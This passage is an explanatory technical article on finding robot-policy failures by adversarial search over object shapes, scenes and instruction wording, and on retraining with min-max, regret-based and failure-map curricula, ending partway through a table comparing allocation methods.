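# Retraining robot policies on failures found by adversarial search

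## Policies, search and retraining: the basic terms

A robot policy is a learned function that turns a robot's observations, and an instruction if there is one, into actions. Many policies succeed almost every time in the conditions they were trained in but fail after a small change, such as a mug with a thicker handle, a camera moved a few centimetres, or a reworded command. An adversarial search looks for these changes automatically. It runs the policy, records where it fails, and uses those results to choose what to try next. Engineers can turn the failures into training data and retrain the policy on them, hoping to make it more robust. But the policy may learn only the particular cases in the new data and remain as fragile as before everywhere else.

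Robotics borrowed some of this vocabulary from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system to find its weak points. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "red-teaming" for a search over object shapes and "blue-teaming" for retraining on the shapes it finds. "Repair" is a plainer word for retraining on data derived from found failures, whatever their source.

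### How a robot policy learns

Most current policies learn by imitation. People perform the task, usually by controlling the robot remotely, and record what the robot observed and did at each moment. Training then makes the policy assign a higher probability to the recorded actions. In the notation of *RL²-VLA* (2026), training maximizes the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings, where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction and a the action that the person chose. The policy learns about mistakes only from these recordings, which contain few of them because skilled operators seldom drop the object. *FAR* (2026), a method for retrying after failures, starts from the observation that a policy that has just failed has hardly any examples of the situation it is in, and that running it again often repeats the same mistake.

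Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The policy acts, a reward scores the outcome (in the simplest case 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise), and training raises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. This lets a policy learn what to do in situations that no person has demonstrated. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes three difficulties with using the method on physical robots: somebody has to reset the scene after every trial, the number of trials is very large, and exploratory movements can damage the robot or its surroundings. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that the method has nonetheless recently become practical at scale. Its main example, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together, and roughly halved the failure rate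 on the hardest of its tasks.

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web, that has been trained further to output robot actions. Its inputs are camera images, an instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints. Many VLAs output a short sequence of actions, which the robot carries out before the model processes new images. Training has a long stage on large robot datasets and a shorter stage on data for a particular task or robot, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) calls pre-training and post-training. According to Kadam and Parsa, π₀, a widely used VLA, was trained on about 10,000 hours of remotely operated robot data. By contrast, several groups have taught a policy a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Repair is part of post-training, so it trains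 the model on a small, unusual dataset after it has learned from a much larger one. This risks forgetting, a loss of performance on tasks or conditions that the policy handled before.

A search may need thousands of attempts, so it usually runs in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the scene and renders what the robot's cameras would see. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the policy finishes the task. Goel and colleagues require a simulator that can load the altered object, run the policy on it with realistic contact and motion, and return a number for how well the task went. Their search uses only these results, so the simulator need not supply gradients, which would show how a small change in the object changes the result. Kadam and Parsa find that few works measure how well simulated success predicts real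 success. One that does is SimplerEnv, a simulator with copies of two real robot set-ups, where simulated and real results correlate strongly.

### Conditions, success rates and search

Let π be the policy and Θ the space of conditions under study. A point θ in Θ fixes everything the experimenter varies before a rollout begins. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, describe a condition with 25 numbers: where each object stands, where the camera is and which way it points, where the light comes from, and the colours of the table and of the reflections. For Goel and colleagues, θ specifies how far to pull chosen points on an object's surface. θ can also be a sentence. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust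 Robot Policies*, search for instructions that, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary, describe the task accurately and still cause a VLA to fail. Object shape, camera position and wording are different perturbation types.

The success rate J(π, θ) is the probability that π finishes the task in condition θ:

J(π, θ) = P(success | π, θ)

An experimenter can only estimate a policy's success rate in a given condition, by running k rollouts and counting the successes. Zhao and colleagues use k = 4 during their search, so every condition scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the policy's true success rate in a condition is 80%, four rollouts will produce two successes or fewer about 18% of the time. A search for low scores will therefore also select some conditions in which the policy usually succeeds but was unlucky during the test.

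The nominal distribution p₀ over Θ describes ordinary conditions, meaning those for which the engineers trained the policy and in which they expect it to work. The nominal success rate is the average of J(π, θ) when θ is drawn from p₀. Zhao and colleagues use a single default condition for each task, θ₀, in place of p₀.

An adversarial search proposes conditions with low J. As an optimization problem:

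minimize J(π, θ) over all θ in G

where G is the part of Θ that counts as plausible. Without G the problem is trivial, since no policy can pick up a mug that stands out of reach. Goel and colleagues admit only physically plausible deformations and can also cap how far the surface points move on average. Zhao and colleagues correct layouts that contradict the instruction. If the command is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, and a candidate layout puts the two far apart, a solver makes the smallest change to the layout that renders the command true again.

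Goel and colleagues' work illustrates how adversarial search operates. Their search generates a random population of deformed shapes, tests the policy on each in simulation, and keeps those with the lowest success. It then copies these shapes, shifts a random subset of the surface points in each copy, and tests again. Searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). To counter this, Zhao and colleagues sort conditions into cells according to the VLA's internal activations at the start of the rollout. Their search is rewarded both for lowering the success rate and for reaching cells in which it has found few failures so far.

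A failure condition is a setting, fixed by the experimenter before the rollout, that makes the policy fail. A failure state is a situation in mid-task from which the policy does not recover, such as having the mug half out of the gripper. A failure found by search can be either.

Fixed benchmarks are one of two older ways of testing that use no feedback from the policy. They put every policy through the same conditions, which their designers chose in advance. This makes policies easy to compare, but the scores can overstate how well they work. On LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that VLA papers report most often, several models now score 97 or 98%. Kadam and Parsa report that two models with scores above 90% on LIBERO dropped to 0% on LIBERO-PRO, a variant that moves the objects slightly from their training positions. On a second variant, LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera viewpoint or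 the robot's starting pose, success fell from about 95% to under 30%. Both variants are also fixed benchmarks, so they test only changes that a person thought of.

Random testing draws θ from a distribution without using earlier results. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. The results also depend heavily on the distribution. Zhao and colleagues tested three VLAs, and the two stronger ones seldom failed when θ was sampled close to the default settings. When θ was sampled evenly from the whole permitted range, the weakest one failed so consistently that no condition in 3,200 rollouts produced both a success and a failure.

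*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial search with random testing on four VLAs. The task was to pick up one of seven objects, with 200 scenes per run and ten runs per method. In the variant that worked best on NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6, the search trains a simple statistical classifier on the scenes it has already run. It then ranks new candidates by how much they differ from earlier scenes and runs the first one that the classifier predicts will cause a failure. GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes and 65.3% of the scenes this search chose. Choosing scenes only for their difference from earlier ones gave a failure rate of 36.5%, about the same as random selection, so the gain came from the classifier. For π₀, the best guided search raised the failure rate from 54.0% to 73.7%. OpenVLA failed in over 95% of scenes under every method, so the search had little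 room to raise its failure rate.

GR00T-N1.6 was the same model throughout, and only the choice of scenes changed. A failure rate under search depends on both the policy and the search, so it does not estimate how often the robot would fail in a home kitchen.

### One turn of the cycle

In an invented example, a policy picks up mugs by the handle and succeeds in 95% of nominal rollouts. The search can vary the handle's thickness, height and angle. It can use 2,000 rollouts, its search budget, which is enough to test 500 handles four times each. One of the handles it returns is thickened, and a longer series of rollouts confirms that the policy succeeds with it only 20% of the time. The gripper closes too early and pushes the mug away.

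To retrain the policy, engineers need examples of what it should have done, which a failed rollout does not contain. A person can take control and give a corrective demonstration, an example of the right action in or just before the failure state. A program can compute a way back to a state from which the task can continue. Sometimes the policy's own occasional successes are enough, and Zhao and colleagues train on these. Failures can also be scarce, since each rollout yields only a few. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a software agent edits the robot and object positions around an observed failure in the simulator to obtain more failures of the same kind, and the system generates corrective experience from them.

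The next step is to retrain the policy, usually on the new data and some of the old. In the mug example, retraining raises success with the thick handle from 20% to 85% but lowers nominal success from 95% to 93%, a mild case of forgetting.

The engineers then search again, this time on the repaired policy, because its weak points may differ from the old one's. The second search finds a handle set close to the rim, on which the repaired policy succeeds 25% of the time. The engineers can't tell from that number alone whether the repair created the weakness or the first search missed it. They could find out by running the old policy on the same handle, which would take a few dozen rollouts.

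Zhao and colleagues run the cycle of search and retraining once. *RoboCoEvo* repeats it and keeps the corrective experience from all earlier rounds in the training data, so that later rounds do not overwrite what the policy has already learned. Other methods build the alternation into the training objective, using a min-max or regret formula in which the conditions change along with the policy.

### Three claims about robustness

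π′ denotes the repaired policy. Saying that π′ is "more robust" can mean that it handles the failures already found, that it handles those a new search finds, or that it fails less often in use. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and the following sections check each against the published evidence.

π′ handles the found cases if J(π′, θ) is higher than J(π, θ) for the conditions θ that the search returned. With the thick handle, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%. Similarly, in the main repair result of Goel and colleagues, retraining on an individual deformed shape improved success on that shape by up to 60 percentage points. Such a result shows that the policy learned the found case, but it doesn't measure success on other handles or shapes.

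The claim that a new search would find fewer or milder failures in π′ than in π, given the same budget, has to be tested with a held-out search, one that had no part in producing the training data. In the mug example, the thick handle is no longer a problem, but the handle near the rim casts doubt on the claim. The strength of the search also matters, because a weak search finds few failures in any policy and would make every repair look good.

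Whether a policy fails less often in use depends on a distribution q, which the search did not need. This distribution describes how often the robot will meet each condition at work. The policy's failure rate in use is the average of 1 − J(π, θ) when θ is drawn from q. Corso and colleagues treat estimating such a probability as a separate task from finding a failure or finding the most likely one. The estimate requires a model of how probable each disturbance is, which must come from expert knowledge or data.

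In the mug example, whether the repair reduces failures overall depends on q. If one mug in ten in a kitchen has a thick handle and the rest are nominal, the old policy fails in 12.5% of attempts (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%) and the repaired one in 7.8% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 15%). If only one mug in a hundred has a thick handle, the repaired policy is worse, failing in about 7.1% of attempts compared with about 5.8% for the old one. The two policies break even when about three mugs in a hundred are thick-handled. The search doesn't provide the share of thick-handled mugs, so the engineers have to measure or estimate it where the robot will work.

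## Which found failures a policy can learn from

In the mug example, the search found a thick handle, and retraining on it worked. The search could also have found a handle too thick for any gripper to close on, in which case retraining would not have helped. Before engineers collect data on a failure, they need to know whether the policy can learn from it.

### Failure conditions and failure states

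A failure condition exists before the robot moves, so engineers can recreate it whenever they want. How much new data they need depends on whether the correct movements change. Rewording an instruction doesn't change them, so Srikanth and colleagues reuse 50 existing demonstrations of a task without operating the robot again. They divide the demonstrations into nine groups and attach a different instruction to each, either the original or one of eight that their search found. New lighting takes only a little more work in a simulator, because the recorded movements stay correct and only the images need rendering again. A new object shape may require a movement that no recording contains, such as a wider grip or an approach from the other side. Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their deformed shapes, so the policy could find such movements by trial and error.

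To learn from a failure state, such as a mug lying on its side under the gripper, a policy needs examples of getting out of it. Attaching new labels to ordinary demonstrations doesn't help, because few of them pass through that state. A failure state is also harder to recreate than a condition, since a small position error can produce a different situation. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from mid-task deviations, replays each state and requires both the gripper and the object to end up within 2 mm of their original positions.

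A single failure can often supply both kinds of data. When the gripper closes too early on the thick handle and pushes the mug away, engineers can teach the robot the right grasp or teach it to fetch a mug that has moved. The right grasp prevents this mistake. The recovery may also help when something else has knocked the mug aside, but it is no use if the repaired policy never gets into that state again.

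### Whether the task is still possible

A condition is feasible if some policy could finish the task in it. Let p\* be the highest success rate any policy could reach there. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a work on self-driving cars, calls a scenario solvable if at least one possible policy gets through it with a result above a safety threshold. Nobody can try every policy, so in practice engineers look for one that succeeds. Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver. *RoboRecover* runs four VLAs five times each and keeps a state if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeed. Zhao and colleagues use the policy under test: if all four rollouts in a condition fail, they set its failure rate to zero, so finding it does not raise the search's score.

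One genuine success proves that a task is possible, but a task may still be possible if every rollout fails. When Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly across the whole permitted range, they found nothing usable for their weakest VLA, π₀-FAST, but found 29 conditions with both successes and failures for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅. The range was the same for each policy, so it contained many possible tasks that π₀-FAST could not do. Four rollouts are also a small sample. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all four about 81% of the time, and the thick handle, which had a 20% success rate, would have a 41% chance of being discarded.

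Other methods build feasibility into the search. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) penalizes the adversary whenever it proposes a condition in which no policy can earn enough reward. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains simulated traffic to create situations where the current driving policy fails to avoid a physically avoidable collision. *FATE* (2026), a robot task generator distinct from FATE-VLA, measures the "feasibility gap", the share of generated tasks whose feasibility score is too low, and alters the tasks to try to shrink it.

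### Whether the condition could occur

A plausible condition is one the robot might actually meet. Plausible conditions can be infeasible. Mei and colleagues point out that another car may move in a way that makes sense for its driver but leaves no way to avoid a crash. An instruction that the robot could carry out but nobody would give is feasible but implausible.

The usual check is to limit the perturbation. Goel and colleagues cap how far an object's surface points can move, and when a shape exceeds the cap, they scale all its displacements down by the same factor. With the cap, their search reduced grasping success on household objects by 58% relative to the original shapes, compared with 76% without it. The typical increase in the shapes' measured complexity fell from 0.041 to 0.002, so most of the drop in success didn't require elaborate shapes. But the cap limits the size of a change,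 and smaller changes aren't always more likely. For example, a slightly bent plug might be rarer than a mug twice the usual size.

People can judge whether an instruction sounds natural. Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 participants to rank three versions of a command from most to least human-sounding. Commands from their own search had an average rank of 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasings by a language model and 2.24 for commands from a search that selects only for failure. On a separate seven-point scale, however, their commands did not score significantly higher than the plain rephrasings. The ranking is also only relative, so all three versions could sound odd. Participants also wrote their own commands, which are a more direct sample of what people would say to a robot.

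### Whether the policy is close enough to success

Write p for the policy's current success rate in a condition, J(π, θ) in the earlier notation. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, define the learnability of a condition as

p(1 − p)

They read p as the chance that an attempt gives the policy a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The product p(1 − p) is also the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, so it is highest where the policy is least consistent.

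| Success rate p | Score p(1 − p) | Chance that four rollouts include both a success and a failure | Place when maximizing p(1 − p) | Place when minimizing p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | last | 1st |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 19% | tied 2nd | 2nd |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% | 1st | 3rd |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19% | tied 2nd | last |

A search that minimizes p ranks the hopeless condition first, while one that maximizes p(1 − p) ranks it last. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (2026), adversarial instructions cut average success from 93.33% to 5.85%. At that average, the mean of p(1 − p) can be at most about 0.055, less than a quarter of its maximum of 0.25.

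*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula for a very simple learner that chooses once between two actions. One action reaches the goal with probability p\*, and the other never does. If the learner picks the useful action with probability a, its success rate is p = a·p\*. Training changes the policy only after a success, which happens with probability p, and the size of the change is proportional to 1 − a, the probability of picking the useless action. Expected progress is therefore proportional to p(1 − a), which equals p(1 − p/p\*). When p\* = 1, this becomes p(1 − p).

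Their general rule for choosing tasks is to maximize p(p\* − p), where p is the policy's success rate and p\* is the best achievable rate. The simple score, p(1 − p), assumes that p\* = 1, which is wrong when success depends partly on luck. Suppose an object slips out of any gripper half the time, so that p\* = 0.5, and the policy already succeeds at that rate. The simple score is 0.25, the highest possible, although the policy has nothing left to learn. The general score is 0. The simple score is common because p\* is seldom known.

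A VLA makes many linked decisions, and training on one condition affects its behaviour in others, so the derivation doesn't apply directly. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which applies the score to language models, notes that the score relies on strong assumptions. The case for excluding p = 0 is stronger. The widely used reinforcement-learning methods GRPO and RLOO compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

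All of this applies to a policy that learns from its own attempts. If a person demonstrates the task, the policy can learn from a condition in which it has never succeeded. Srikanth and colleagues already have demonstrations for every reworded instruction, and they use p(1 − p) instead to steer the search away from extreme and unrealistic wording. The score guards against such wording only indirectly, since a policy could succeed half the time on a very strange sentence.

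### Four hard cases

A plug can become so deformed that it no longer fits its socket. If the only reward is for full insertion, a policy trained by trial and error learns nothing from such a plug. If there is also a reward for getting close, the policy may learn to press the plug against the socket, and if there is a penalty for hard contact, it may learn not to try. Goel and colleagues guard against this by fixing many points on the connector head so that only the rest of the plug changes shape. They also tested an extra step in which an image-generation model makes deformed objects look more natural. They left it out because, on a USB plug, it overrode the fixed points and distorted the head about 60 times as much as the method without it, by their distance measure. This evidently happened because the model had learned from images of everyday objects, which differ too much from industrial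 parts.

The harm from training on an instruction that nobody would say is less obvious. Srikanth and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". Pairing that sentence with a demonstration of pushing a can teaches the policy a correct but rarely useful association. It also leaves less data for other instructions. If 50 demonstrations are divided among nine instructions, each gets five or six, including the one that people actually use. The harm is worse if the search produces a sentence that describes another task, because the old demonstration is then wrong for it and training on the pair teaches the policy to disregard what it was told.

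Some failures are products of the simulator's contact model, the part that computes friction and forces when objects touch. Training on one teaches the policy to compensate for a fault that the real robot doesn't have. The score p(1 − p) doesn't exclude these failures, because the policy may succeed half the time in a faulty simulation. They can be checked by trying the same case outside that simulator. Goel and colleagues printed two deformed plugs and ran 40 physical trials with each. The policy succeeded 22.5% and 55% of the time, close to the simulated 25% and 45%. The printed plugs had the same simplified geometry as the simulated ones, which had been split into convex pieces to keep the number of contacts manageable. The trials confirmed the contact physics for these two shapes but could not show whether the simplification had contributed to the failures.

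The last case is a success check that wrongly reports failure. Kanwal and colleagues count a rollout as successful if the robot has grasped the object and lifted it. If the height threshold in such a check were slightly too strict and it missed half of all good lifts, a policy that always succeeds would appear to have p = 0.5 and receive the top score. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy to lift higher, which would satisfy the check without helping the user. The error would do less harm if the policy were trained to imitate its own recorded successes, since the rollouts that pass are still good. The opposite error is more dangerous for that method, because the policy would learn to imitate failures recorded as successes. Watching a sample of the recorded rollouts is a quick way to catch both errors.

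### Evidence of harm

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument against training on infeasible conditions. If a policy always trains on its worst condition, and every policy fails under that condition, then all policies get the same worst-case result, even one that does nothing. The policy also gets no practice on conditions it could have learned to handle.

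Experiments also suggest that infeasible training cases harm policies, though few isolate the effect. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* compared its penalized adversary with one that seeks the worst case, with random conditions, and with an adversary that maximizes regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. In a grid world and three simulated control tasks, the penalty produced policies that were more robust across the feasible conditions. The comparison with the worst-case adversary comes closest to measuring the harm of infeasible cases. In driving, Mei and colleagues report up to 40.6% fewer training steps and fewer collisions than a baseline, but their method also changes how often the policy trains on each scenario, so the gains can't be attributed to solvability alone.

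The evidence for VLAs is more limited. Zhao and colleagues can't train on conditions where all four rollouts failed, because there is no successful rollout to copy. Srikanth and colleagues did find a case where training caused serious harm, but the training data was plain rephrasings. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions fell from 97.4% to 62.2% after training on them, while the same procedure left π₀.₅ unchanged at 96.8%. Implausible wording is unlikely to explain the drop, since participants had rated the rephrasings about as human-like as the instructions found by search. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA-OFT overfitted to irrelevant details of the text.

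### Whether the most damaging failures are the best training data

Training on the conditions with the lowest success rates offers the policy the largest gains only if improvement is possible under those conditions, the training method can achieve it, and the low scores reflect a weakness in the policy.

The possible gain is p\* − p, so a condition where the policy always fails offers a large improvement only if another policy could do well there. The harder the search, the less safe it is to assume this. Suppose 1% of all conditions are impossible, and the policy always fails in another 1% that are possible. A search that returns only total failures will then return impossible conditions half the time. Searching for the lowest success rates also favors conditions with simulator faults or broken success checks, for the same reason.

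The results of Goel and colleagues don't clearly support the argument. Their search minimized success and retraining on its results worked, but the two shapes on which they trained separate policies had success rates of 25% and 45%, which give p(1 − p) scores of 0.19 and 0.25, so a policy could still learn from them by trial and error. Srikanth and colleagues more directly compared instructions chosen for failure alone with instructions chosen by p(1 − p). Training on the failure-only set gave a higher average success rate on one VLA, almost the same rate on a second and a lower rate on the third. The searches also differed in the range of styles they covered, so this comparison doesn't settle which score is better.

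The argument is strongest when the right behaviour comes from outside the policy. If a person can grasp a handle that the policy never manages, a demonstration shows that the task is possible and gives the policy an example to learn from. A policy that learns only from its own attempts learns nothing from that handle until it succeeds by chance, so an easier handle that it grasps about half the time is a better place to start.

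## Fixed failure sets and curricula that follow the policy

A fixed failure set is a list of conditions that a single search found on one version of the policy. Engineers collect training data for these conditions, retrain the policy and stop. One of the recipes in *Failing Forward* (2026) works this way on simulated manipulation tasks. It runs a policy trained only on successful demonstrations, collects the failures, corrects them with a motion planner and fine-tunes the policy on the corrections. Searching only once saves compute, and engineers can compare several repairs on identical data.

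A fixed set goes out of date as the policy improves. Once the mug policy succeeds with the thick handle 85% of the time, more data on that handle improves it little, and the set doesn't include the handle near the rim. Engineers can instead use a curriculum that follows the policy, searching again, or at least measuring again, after each round of training and choosing the next data accordingly. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), a policy trained on only a few demonstrations practises in a simulated copy of its workspace, and further training uses the points where its attempts went wrong. Repeating the search takes more rollouts. It also turns training into a contest between two changing programs, which can go wrong in ways that training on a fixed set cannot.

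### Min-max training

The usual objective for a search that follows the policy is

max over π of [ min over θ in G of J(π, θ) ]

The inner minimum is the adversarial search described earlier. The outer maximum selects the policy that performs best under its own worst condition. That condition depends on π, so the search has to run again whenever π changes.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so practical methods alternate between training the policy and training its adversary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks together in a simulator. The "protagonist" controls a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper, while the "adversary" pushes on chosen points, such as the hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Each network trains for some iterations while the other is frozen,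 then they switch. The adversary has to keep learning because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, the protagonist could overfit to a fixed one. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four locomotion tasks, these policies earned a higher average reward than policies trained without an adversary, even in tests where nothing pushed the robot.

Alternating updates can also cycle. Suppose a policy can approach a mug with its gripper wide open or half closed. The wide approach succeeds with 90% of thick handles and 30% of thin ones, and the half-closed approach does the reverse. If the policy uses the wide approach, the adversary selects thin handles, and training switches the policy to the half-closed approach. The adversary then selects thick handles, and training switches it back. Every update raises success on the current handle, but the worst case stays at 30%.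 Choosing either approach with equal probability would give 60% on both handles, and a policy that chose its approach by looking at the handle could reach 90%.

Several later methods try to make training the protagonist against an adversary more stable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) compares schedules in which the adversary gets one or three updates per protagonist update. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), the adversary sometimes plays an average of its past strategies, so the protagonist keeps practising against old disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both agents for keeping some randomness in their actions. *UACER* (2025) still lists convergence among the difficulties it tries to solve.

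Min-max training, like any search for the lowest success rate, also favours impossible conditions. Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary's force. With a limit of zero, their method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very high limit, training becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible, so someone has to choose a value in between. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, gradually make the adversarial traffic more aggressive and more frequent as they train driving policies.

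In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) also raised the difficulty gradually, but they used simulated environments with random conditions, a method called automatic domain randomization. A policy trained only in these simulations manipulated a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered hand.

### Regret

Regret measures how much better another policy could have done in the same condition. With p for the policy's success rate and p\* for the best achievable rate, as before,

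regret = p\* − p

The handles below are invented. The last column is the general learning score from the previous section, which equals regret multiplied by p.

| Handle | Best achievable rate p\* | Policy's rate p | Regret | p(p\* − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too thick for any gripper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned away from the robot | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Thickened | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
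| So slippery that half of all grasps fail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The policy always fails on both the handle that is too thick and the one that is turned away, so a search for the lowest success rate can't distinguish them. Regret is 0 for the thick handle, which is impossible, and 0.80 for the one turned away. The learning score is 0 for both, so maximizing regret works best when the policy has another source of examples or can work up to the hard case through easier ones.

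Because p\* is seldom known, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second learner. In its method, PAIRED, an adversary designs an environment, such as a maze, and two agents attempt it. The protagonist is the agent the engineers want to train, and the antagonist serves as the comparison. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents fail and it gets no reward. It gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so as the protagonist learns to solve these, the adversary has to design new ones.

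Dennis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose every success returns between 0.9 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable condition then has a regret of at most 0.1 in any condition, while a policy that fails in a solvable condition has a regret of at least 0.8 there. Minimizing the largest regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable condition, if one exists. Min-max training has no such guarantee if even one condition is impossible.

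The guarantee applies to true regret, but PAIRED uses an estimate that can be wrong. In practice, Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best. This reduces noise but overstates regret when success depends on luck. Suppose both agents have a 50% chance of opening a slippery handle on each attempt, and each makes four attempts. The antagonist will succeed at least once 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.44, although the true regret is 0.

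Later work found other weaknesses:

- If the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can no longer train the protagonist, according to *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021).
- An adversary that can tell the two agents apart may give the antagonist trivial tasks and the protagonist impossible ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as a way of raising the measured regret without producing useful tasks.
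- Training can stall, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed. If a camera can't distinguish thick handles from thin ones, the gripper policy above can't do better than 60% on both, which leaves a regret of 0.30 that no training removes. The adversary keeps choosing these handles, even if the policy could still improve on others with a smaller regret. Beukman and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReMiDi, that continues learning in such cases.

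### A failure map that changes with the policy

A direct comparison of fixed and updated failure data comes from driving rather than manipulation. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained two VLAs, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, and a third driving model, LAW. In their main test, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They reconstructed 140 street scenes from recorded drives, inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian, and had a rule-based expert driver produce the correct trajectory for the models to imitate.

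The time to collision when the pedestrian becomes visible determines how hard a scene is. Luo and colleagues divide it into four bins between 1.10 and 2.00 seconds. After each round of training they measure the failure rate in every bin, meaning the share of scenes in which the model plans a path that hits the pedestrian. These rates form the "failure map", which sets each bin's share of the next round's new scenes:

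q(b) = max(m(b), 0.05) / Σ max(m(b′), 0.05)

Here m(b) is the latest failure rate in bin b, q(b) is the bin's share, and the sum runs over all four bins. The floor of 0.05 keeps some new data in bins that the model already handles. The first round generates 500 scenes, spread evenly, and each later round generates 400. With invented failure rates, the allocation would work as follows:

| Time to collision | Failure rate after round 1 | New scenes in round 2 | Failure rate after round 2 | New scenes in round 3 |
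|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10–1.15 s | 50% | 200 | 25% | 125 |
| 1.15–1.35 s | 30% | 120 | 30% | 150 |
| 1.35–1.60 s | 15% | 60 | 20% | 100 |
| 1.60–2.00 s | 2% | 20 | 2% | 25 |

If the map were frozen, round 3 would use the same numbers as round 2, and half the new scenes would still go to the top bin even though its failure rate had halved.

If a bin contained only impossible scenes, this formula would give it a large share forever. Luo and colleagues prevent that by admitting only scenes in which the expert can stop in time without braking harder than 8 m/s². p\* is then 1, so the failure rate equals the regret. But the search is coarse, because it moves data among four bins that people defined in advance and can't discover a type of failure outside them.

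The new scenes are only a small part of the training data. In each round, the training distribution is

p_train = (1 − ρ) p_gen + ρ p_orig

where p_gen is the generated data, p_orig is ordinary recorded driving and ρ is 0.8. About 30% of the generated data consists of paired controls, which show the same street and parked vehicle without a pedestrian. Up to 10% comes from earlier rounds.

Luo and colleagues keep two sets of test scenes, each with 200 pedestrian scenes from 20 streets and a control for every scene. They use the development set to build the failure map and choose which version of the model to keep, and the sealed test set only for the final scores. The two sets come from different recordings but share a scene template and bins, so the sealed scores measure performance on new streets, not on new kinds of hazard.

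Over five rounds, AutoVLA's collision-free rate on the sealed set rose from 0.261 to 0.579, and ReCogDrive's rose from 0.390 to 0.765. This rate is the share of test moments at which the planned path avoids the pedestrian. The test moments run from just before the pedestrian appears until the car should have stopped. Most of the improvement came from slowing down before the parked vehicle, as the expert does in every scene. ReCogDrive braked in response to the pedestrian in only 18.5% of scenes, up from 4.5%.

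Luo and colleagues also retrained both VLAs to stop at stop signs. When they started from the original models, four rounds raised the rate of correct stops from 0.100 to 0.897 for AutoVLA and from 0 to 0.667 for ReCogDrive. When they started from the models already retrained on pedestrians, the rates reached only 0.599 and 0.358. These models kept most of what they had learned about pedestrians, with collision-free rates falling by 0.010 and 0.032.

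### How much updating the map helped

To isolate the effect of the map, Luo and colleagues took ReCogDrive after its first round and continued training it in four ways for the same number of steps. The sealed-set collision-free rates were:

| How new scenes were allocated | 40,000 steps | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated failure map | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| Frozen failure map | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
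| Equal share for each bin | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
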